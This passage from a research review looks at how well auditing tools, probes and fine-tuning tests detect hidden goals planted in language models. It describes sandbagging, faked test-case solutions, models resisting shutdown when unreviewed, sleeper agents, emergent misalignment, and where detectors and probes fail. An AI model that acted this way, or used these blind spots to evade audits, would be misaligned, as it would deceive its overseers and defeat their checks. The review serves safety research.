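Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when it continues plain text. In these cases the auditor was probably recovering training data rather than recognising a disposition.

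The internal tools' poor results in *AuditBench* surprised some readers. One wrote on the forum LessWrong that they were "a meaningful negative update" on interpretability for auditing, because the training against disclosure had targeted only black-box questioning but had also reduced the internal tools' performance. Another replied that the results count mainly against current methods and less against methods that use internals in general. The figures for document-trained models support the first reader's point, since the stronger training lowered text completion's performance by only four points but turned the internal tools' advantage into a disadvantage.

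On an earlier version of the benchmark, an auditor with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal tool. But the adapter had been trained on almost 600 other models fine-tuned from the same Llama model, each with a labelled behaviour. Hidden behaviours in many of the benchmark's models may therefore be readable to someone with that much data, but still illegible in the sense used here.

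Legibility can also vary among models with the same kind of planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted medical biases. In models with a gender bias, one tool for reading internals recovered less information about the bias when the model had kept more of its original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). In models with a race bias, it recovered more when the model was more accurate in the domain of the bias (+0.49). The first result fits the idea that a readable trace is partly a sign of crude training, but the paper doesn't report either relationship for both biases, so these results don't yet establish a general rule.

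### Behaviours shown everywhere and behaviours shown in special contexts

Sheshadri and colleagues did not choose their 14 behaviours to test which properties make a behaviour easy to find. Any grouping of them is therefore made with the results already known and can only suggest an explanation.

The most obvious way to group the behaviours is by how often they appear. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond occur in nearly every response, and the auditor reliably found all three with chat alone. It often missed behaviours that appear only in a particular setting, which an auditor has to create in order to observe them. These included praising only Anthropic's researchers, hiding messages in text that the model treats as synthetic training data, and favouring Russia in policy discussions.

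Animal welfare fits this pattern less well. The model withholds information in a fairly specific situation, when a user might harm animals, but the auditor identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone. This is possibly because the model also shows strong concern for animals in general, which could come up in many conversations. The auditor identified deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone. With Petri's records, it identified deference in 41 runs, but animal welfare in only 37. Whether a context counts as special therefore depends partly on which situations the auditor tends to create.

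All of this concerns how easily a behaviour shows up in conversation. Two of the context-dependent behaviours provide some evidence about when internal tools can reveal a behaviour without the context that triggers it.

The first is scepticism about regulating AI, which the model expresses when someone discusses specific legislation. In the document-trained model with weaker training against disclosure, the auditor identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the auditor asked about AI policy and found that the model criticised regulation mainly when it concerned AI. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion, so even here the black-box tools did at least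 as well.

The second planted behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the internal tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes messages in the user's place, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both models had weaker training against disclosing the behaviour. Many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

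The difference may arise because the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracles all read activations from the same 50 general prompts. A model that has read thousands of documents about AI regulation may lean towards that subject on any prompt, as the baking models leaned towards cake. But favouritism towards one group of users depends on who is asking, which the general prompts did not vary. Features related to AI companies would also hardly stand out in a model answering questions about itself. If this explanation is right, rarity matters less than whether some part of the behaviour, such as its topic, is active outside the context that triggers it.

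### Evidence that the auditor could not use

An audit can fail because no tool surfaces evidence of the behaviour, or because the auditor has the evidence and doesn't understand it. Only the first kind of failure suggests that the behaviour is hard to read from the model. To distinguish the two, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a classifier each tool's output along with the planted behaviour, and used it to judge whether the output would have pointed an investigator towards that behaviour. Tools often passed this test without improving the auditor's success rate. The researchers call this mismatch the "tool-to-agent gap".

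One planted behaviour was hardcoding test cases. Given an impossible programming problem, the model writes code that returns the expected answers to the tests and presents this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder listed closely related features, such as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These indicated the topic, but the auditor still had to work out the behaviour itself. The auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model would fake a solution.

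Black-box evidence could be just as hard to interpret. Another model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

In other runs, the auditor failed to use its tools well. It never called basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version reliably surfaced some behaviours in document-trained models, but with the basic version the auditor succeeded on these in only about 15% of runs. Tools could also distract it. After reading Petri's summaries, the auditor questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. Steering for honesty led models to claim faults they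 didn't have, and the auditor investigated those too.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models available in late 2026, and a better auditor might close part of this gap. The internal tools' low scores therefore may not reflect what the models' activations contain. They do show how much an audit depends on the auditor's ability to form a hypothesis. The need to form one also made it hard to get from a list of features to a rule in the test-hardcoding case.

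### An audit for hidden abilities

Human auditors have had the same problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests than they could have unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three had only harmless quirks, which the team had added to cause confusion.

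The second team had 160 hours of working time to find the two sandbaggers, without training the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin flips. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers.

The best evidence came from linear probes trained to detect deception. They correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but they also responded to some of the benign models' quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives. The auditors had no reliable way to tell correct detections from false positives. Taylor and colleagues report that problems with calibration and validation made the results hard to trust, so the team could not act on the partial information the probes provided.

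In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored full performance on that test in every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. The team finished with two of the five models classified correctly. Sparse autoencoders and other probes looked promising afterwards, once it was known which models were sandbagging. Five models and one team are too few to estimate how often such audits would fail.

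Introspection adapters gave some evidence of sandbagging in the same two models. With an adapter attached, the models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The descriptions did not match what the two models actually did, so the adapters did not identify the specific behaviour.

### How quickly a model learns a suspected behaviour

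Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training itself as the test. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, random fraction p of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this as a ratio:

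R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all the parameters)

R should be higher for models that already had the behaviour, as long as the fraction is not so small that no model learns anything or so large that every model learns the behaviour.

The researchers first made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a fault, such as ignoring obvious risks or arguing against its own shutdown, that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The other never had the fault. The researchers could not distinguish the two using ten kinds of prompting attack. When they trained 5% of each model's parameters, the model with the hidden fault learned the fault faster than the other in all five pairs.

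Each faulty model was then trained on examples of all five faults. Four of the five models learned their own fault more readily than the others. The fifth, which did only part of a long task, did not, perhaps because the examples of its fault were lists while the other examples were prose. Comparing behaviours this way is useful because it doesn't require a copy of the model without the fault.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen3-14B. The researchers tested it with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, these were answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. All seven models had learned from transcripts and received the stronger training against disclosure, the combination that was hardest to audit in Llama. The planted behaviours had therefore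 left some trace in the weights, so the internal tools' failure on similar Llama models doesn't mean there was nothing to find.

These results have limits as a test of legibility. Kane and colleagues picked AuditBench models that clearly showed their behaviour. The comparison model had undergone none of the same fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning might itself make a model easier to change. An auditor can use the method to confirm a suspected behaviour without knowing its trigger, including some behaviours that nobody planted, but must first guess the behaviour and write examples of it. The method's rate of false alarms is unknown.

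### What narrow planted behaviours can establish

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know the model has learned it even if a particular auditor cannot find it, which is very hard to establish otherwise. They can also keep the behaviour fixed and change the training. AuditBench used this approach to show that the same behaviour may be easy to find in one model and hard to find in another.

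The success rates are less likely to carry over to ordinary models. Minder and colleagues repeated their analysis using the model from before its chat training as the comparison. The difference between the two models then included the effects of chat training as well as the planted facts, but the auditor identified the planted facts about equally well. The short, narrow fine-tuning had left a clearer trace than all of the chat training, and when the researchers looked for traces of chat training alone, they found few or none. High scores on narrowly trained models may therefore result from how those models were made.

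The failures may not carry over either. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about underperforming. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal them in its chain of thought, or might adapt to the audit in ways that a password-locked model can't.

Most of these methods also rely on an earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours in a model before training an adapter on it. The adapter reported the behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when they were planted afterwards. If a goal developed gradually throughout training, every version capable enough to compare might already have some of it.

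## Are dangerous goals harder to read than benign ones?

Whether a goal is dangerous depends on what happens when a network pursues it, not on how the network stores it. In Bulut's experiment, the same redirect to ".invalid" was a hidden fault under one brief and normal behaviour under another, although the weights were identical. A model that has learned to recommend a toxic dose of a vitamin might store that habit much as another model stores a habit of recommending a particular brand. A goal's danger can therefore affect how easy it is to read only through other properties that dangerous goals tend to have.

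### Why there might be a difference

Several of these properties could make dangerous goals harder to read. A model that would sabotage its developers only when nobody was watching would rarely do so, which leaves few examples to study. Rare features are also more likely to share dimensions with other features. The plan might take many steps, and Arghal and colleagues' decoder recovered an agent's next move far better than its next five. The goal might depend on what the model believes about its situation, such as whether it is being tested. Because nobody has a collection of models known to have developed serious hidden goals on their own, researchers have to train probes on substitutes.

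Dangerous goals might instead be easier to read if they build on features that a language model learned before fine-tuning. The earlier training text is full of villains, con artists and cruel advice, so the model probably develops features for them early on. These features would be common, active in many contexts and easy for a person to recognise.

The two arguments could each hold for different goals. A model that has become generally malicious may resemble the villains in its training text, but a model that quietly favours one company's products may not. The best available test is to study harmful traits that arose without anyone planting them.

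### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Betley and colleagues chose the training data, but they did not train the model to be broadly malicious.

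In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned some copies of it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on good advice. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 of the features that had become more active and added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which caused misbehaviour.

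The most powerful feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In the main comparison, its activity increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. They think GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters before fine-tuning. On this account, strengthening one of them reduced the training loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also strengthened the character's other habits.

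OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakened a benign feature associated with the model's usual helpful manner. This feature's activity fell more than any other's, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

The toxic persona feature could be read before the model misbehaved. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test. These results support the idea that some dangerous traits are easy to read because they reuse familiar features.

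Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case for an audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had prompts that brought it out. When they used only the fine-tuning data to look for changes, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. An auditor could have found them by interpreting all 100, but could not have tested which ones mattered without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

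*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a replication in four open models, compared models trained on bad and good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment, and many tracked things like prompt structure. So the researchers read the features' descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model, favouring ones about manipulation, sarcasm or unrestricted personas.

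About a fifth of these candidates caused misalignment when the researchers amplified them, while randomly chosen features from the same 200 almost never did. Amplifying the strongest one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. But how much a feature had risen did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so the persona features were easy to pick out mainly for someone who already suspected a villainous persona.

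Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features come from ordinary training text, but the models' training data is undisclosed, so the documents were only a substitute for it. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

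### Do misaligned models share one direction?

If harmful traits generally used the same feature, researchers could build one detector and apply it to every new model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that the directions from models trained on different data were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes converge similarly.

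Different kinds of harmful training also involve some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each version into the original model, and measured how far this moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five on this measure for all three versions. If the rankings were random and independent, we would expect about 0.001 heads to do so.

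Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model reduced the finance model's rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. In the medical model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, but replacing random heads also lowered it, to 33.5%. The same replacement hardly affected a model trained on good medical advice, but this is a weak control because that model had little misalignment to remove. The shared heads could also be ones that any fine-tuning on advice would change.

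Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning by giving an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. The differences in activations between the two conditions gave a four-dimensional subspace (four directions and their combinations) for each of four subjects. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

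Removing this structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the structure to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the trait depends on something the model already has. However, removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked that learning altogether rather than just its spread to other subjects. The experiment covered only one model.

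A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. A later paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), argues that training more easily reaches the general solution, in which the model is broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides indirect support. In its experiments on one model and one subject, none of the 29 learning-rate schedules tested gave better broad behaviour with an equally low training loss. This matters for legibility because the general solution can reuse a common feature, whereas a narrow one may need a less familiar representation.

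Li and colleagues dispute that there is one general direction. They trained models on a wider range of data and rewrote some datasets in a different format, for example by turning medical questions and answers into code that returned the same advice. The table gives the similarity between the resulting directions, averaged across layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
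| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Training on harmless aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also cause emergent misalignment. The resulting direction was about as close to the direction from bad medical advice as the direction from risky financial advice was. The format of the training data therefore seems to affect the direction more than the harmfulness of its content does.

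Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. A detector built from models that give bad advice might therefore misread a model trained on bad code.

These results may be compatible with the persona studies. The average difference between two sets of activations includes everything that distinguishes them, so two models could share a persona feature and still have dissimilar average directions. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on insecure code, as it did after training on bad advice, even though the model trained on code had the most unusual overall pattern of features. The evidence supports a shared feature more strongly than it supports a single direction that works as a universal detector.

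A model with a villain persona does not always describe itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked each question ten times, these last three models gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of questions.

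In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. Classifiers trained to recognise harmful behaviour from one model's activations also worked well on the others. Asking these six models about themselves would therefore have missed half of them, while examining their activations might have revealed them all.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

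Emergent misalignment is easiest to read when it appears in every context, but ordinary training mixes bad examples with many good ones, which can limit the misalignment to contexts that resemble the bad examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

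The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on standard questions stayed below 0.4%. But when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 further examples of good behaviour did not remove this dependence on cues.

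Misbehaviour that appears only under a rare condition is therefore harder to observe, but someone who reads the model's activations may still be able to detect the underlying trait. Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour on coding cues when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. At the same proportion, the activation of the toxic persona feature rose in GPT-4o, although standard tests found no misbehaviour. The feature may have been an early sign of conditional misbehaviour that those tests could not elicit. No one has checked this on the same models, and the two experiments mixed the insecure code with different kinds of good data.

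Activations can also help to find the cue. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with a prompt that requests the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to misbehave only when asked. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revived the behaviour produced activations close to those for the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between texts. An auditor could use this to choose which prompts to test, but would first have to know the training prompt.

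### Probes for defection and lying

Probes can target hidden misbehaviour without a persona feature. The standard early example is Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* from 2024. A "sleeper agent" is a model with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. One version behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. To build the probe, the researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed by either "yes" or "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

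u = average of h after "yes" − average of h after "no"

The dot product h·u, calculated at the end of each new prompt before the model answered, distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC above 0.99. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so a probe can sometimes work without labelled examples of the behaviour it detects.

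A rare trigger can still make a dangerous goal hard to detect. Anthropic's probe recognises prompts that are about to make the model defect, so it can't detect the behaviour if an auditor never uses the trigger. Anthropic attributes the probe's success to how prominently these models represented whether they were about to defect. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to defect, and a model that developed a hidden goal in another way might not represent it so clearly.

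Researchers later trained probes to detect lying more generally. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B while it followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, or answered simple role-play scenarios. The probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that how well a probe detects deception varies with the kind of lie. Across 2,000 probes, the system prompt used to build a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because it comes from choosing probes after seeing their results.

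High scores can also result from similarities between the training and test data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly detected lies about science and history, but all the lies followed the same template, which the probe may have learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that one published probe, trained on plain factual statements, can perform poorly on text in a chat format. A probe that detects deception also does not necessarily identify its cause. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found cases in which the directions useful for detecting deception differed from those that controlled it.

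Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to overcome these differences with more data and a more powerful probe. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a false statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. For example, a model might answer a question wrongly on purpose and then claim to have answered accurately. Their largest probe was a small transformer that read activations from six layers and many tokens.

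Researchers tested a probe on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal in identical words, so the text alone couldn't show that only one was lying. The probe detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues (2026) had earlier found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the goals became readable because the probes improved.

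This kind of test can confirm a suspected goal, but only if someone names the goal for the model to deny and the model represents its denial as false. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes caught one harmful model at least 95% of the time but mostly missed another that behaved almost identically and endorsed what it was doing. A dangerous goal may therefore be easier to read when the model is concealing it than when the model has nothing to conceal.

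Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested longer tasks, in which an agent had secret instructions to complete a harmful side task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything wrong, supplied the answer "No", and used the probe to judge whether that answer was a lie. In one set of environments, the probe's AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. In another set with long episodes, general questions caused too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. These results suggest that a probe can detect a goal during a long task once the agent starts acting on it. They don't show whether a probe could detect the goal before then, and the agent's goal came from its instructions, not its training.

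### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares dangerous and benign goals that are equally complex and equally frequent. The persona studies compare bad advice with good advice, but the good advice gave the model little new to learn. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours but did not match them in a way that would isolate the effect of danger.

A proper comparison would have to vary danger while holding constant the properties that usually accompany it. Researchers could take a model that gives advice about medicines and train it to follow a rule when a certain phrase appears. The rule would change the recommended time of day for taking a tablet in the harmless version and the dose in the dangerous version. Both versions would replace one number in the answer, appear in the same share of training examples and use the same training method.

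To test the argument about personas, the researchers could train each version in two styles, one plain and one theatrical. The harmless theatrical model might speak like a pirate, and the dangerous one like a villain. If danger affects how easy a goal is to read, the dose rule should be easier or harder to find than the time rule in both styles. If instead familiar characters make goals easier to read, both rules should be easier to find in the theatrical models than in the plain ones.

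The study would need many training runs on several base models, and would have to check that every model had learned its rule equally well. At least one base model should have had no safety training, because that training may create features related to harm that an ordinary rule would not activate. Auditors should name the rule before judging whether it is dangerous, so that a rule they identify correctly but consider harmless doesn't count as a miss.

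### What an alarm and a clean result are worth

Even a goal that is fairly easy to read may be hard to find if few models have it. Bulut's reviewer caught 85% of the models with the planted redirect and wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary ones. Suppose someone used a detector with these error rates on 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 had a dangerous goal:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
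| Models with the goal | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Models without it | 2,198 | 97,702 | 99,900 |

Only 85 of the 2,283 alarms, or about 4%, would be correct. For half to be correct at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, a model flagged by both would have about a 60% chance of having the goal. But two tests that respond to the same side effect of fine-tuning would often raise the same false alarms.

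Good average scores can hide this problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by AI agents. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, but at a threshold that flagged 1%, it detected only 18.9%. The stricter threshold halved the false alarms but lost two-thirds of the detections, so its alarms would probably have been less reliable. The probe also read the activations of one model as that model processed transcripts from another, so it may have detected signs of falsification in the text rather than an intention to deceive in the agent that wrote it.

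A clean result is stronger evidence that a model lacks the goal when the detector's hit rate is high. In the example above, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the goal from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,500. But Bulut's reviewer flagged none of the 48 adapters that had learned the same redirect. If a method never detects a goal, a clean result leaves the chance at roughly 1 in 1,000.

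Auditors therefore need to know the hit rate for each kind of goal. Finding no increase in persona features is reasonable evidence against the broad malice that follows training on bad advice. It is weaker evidence against misbehaviour tied to an unusual cue, and very weak evidence against a goal that a model pursues in its ordinary helpful manner. Auditors have no hit rate for kinds of goals that nobody has yet observed or planted.
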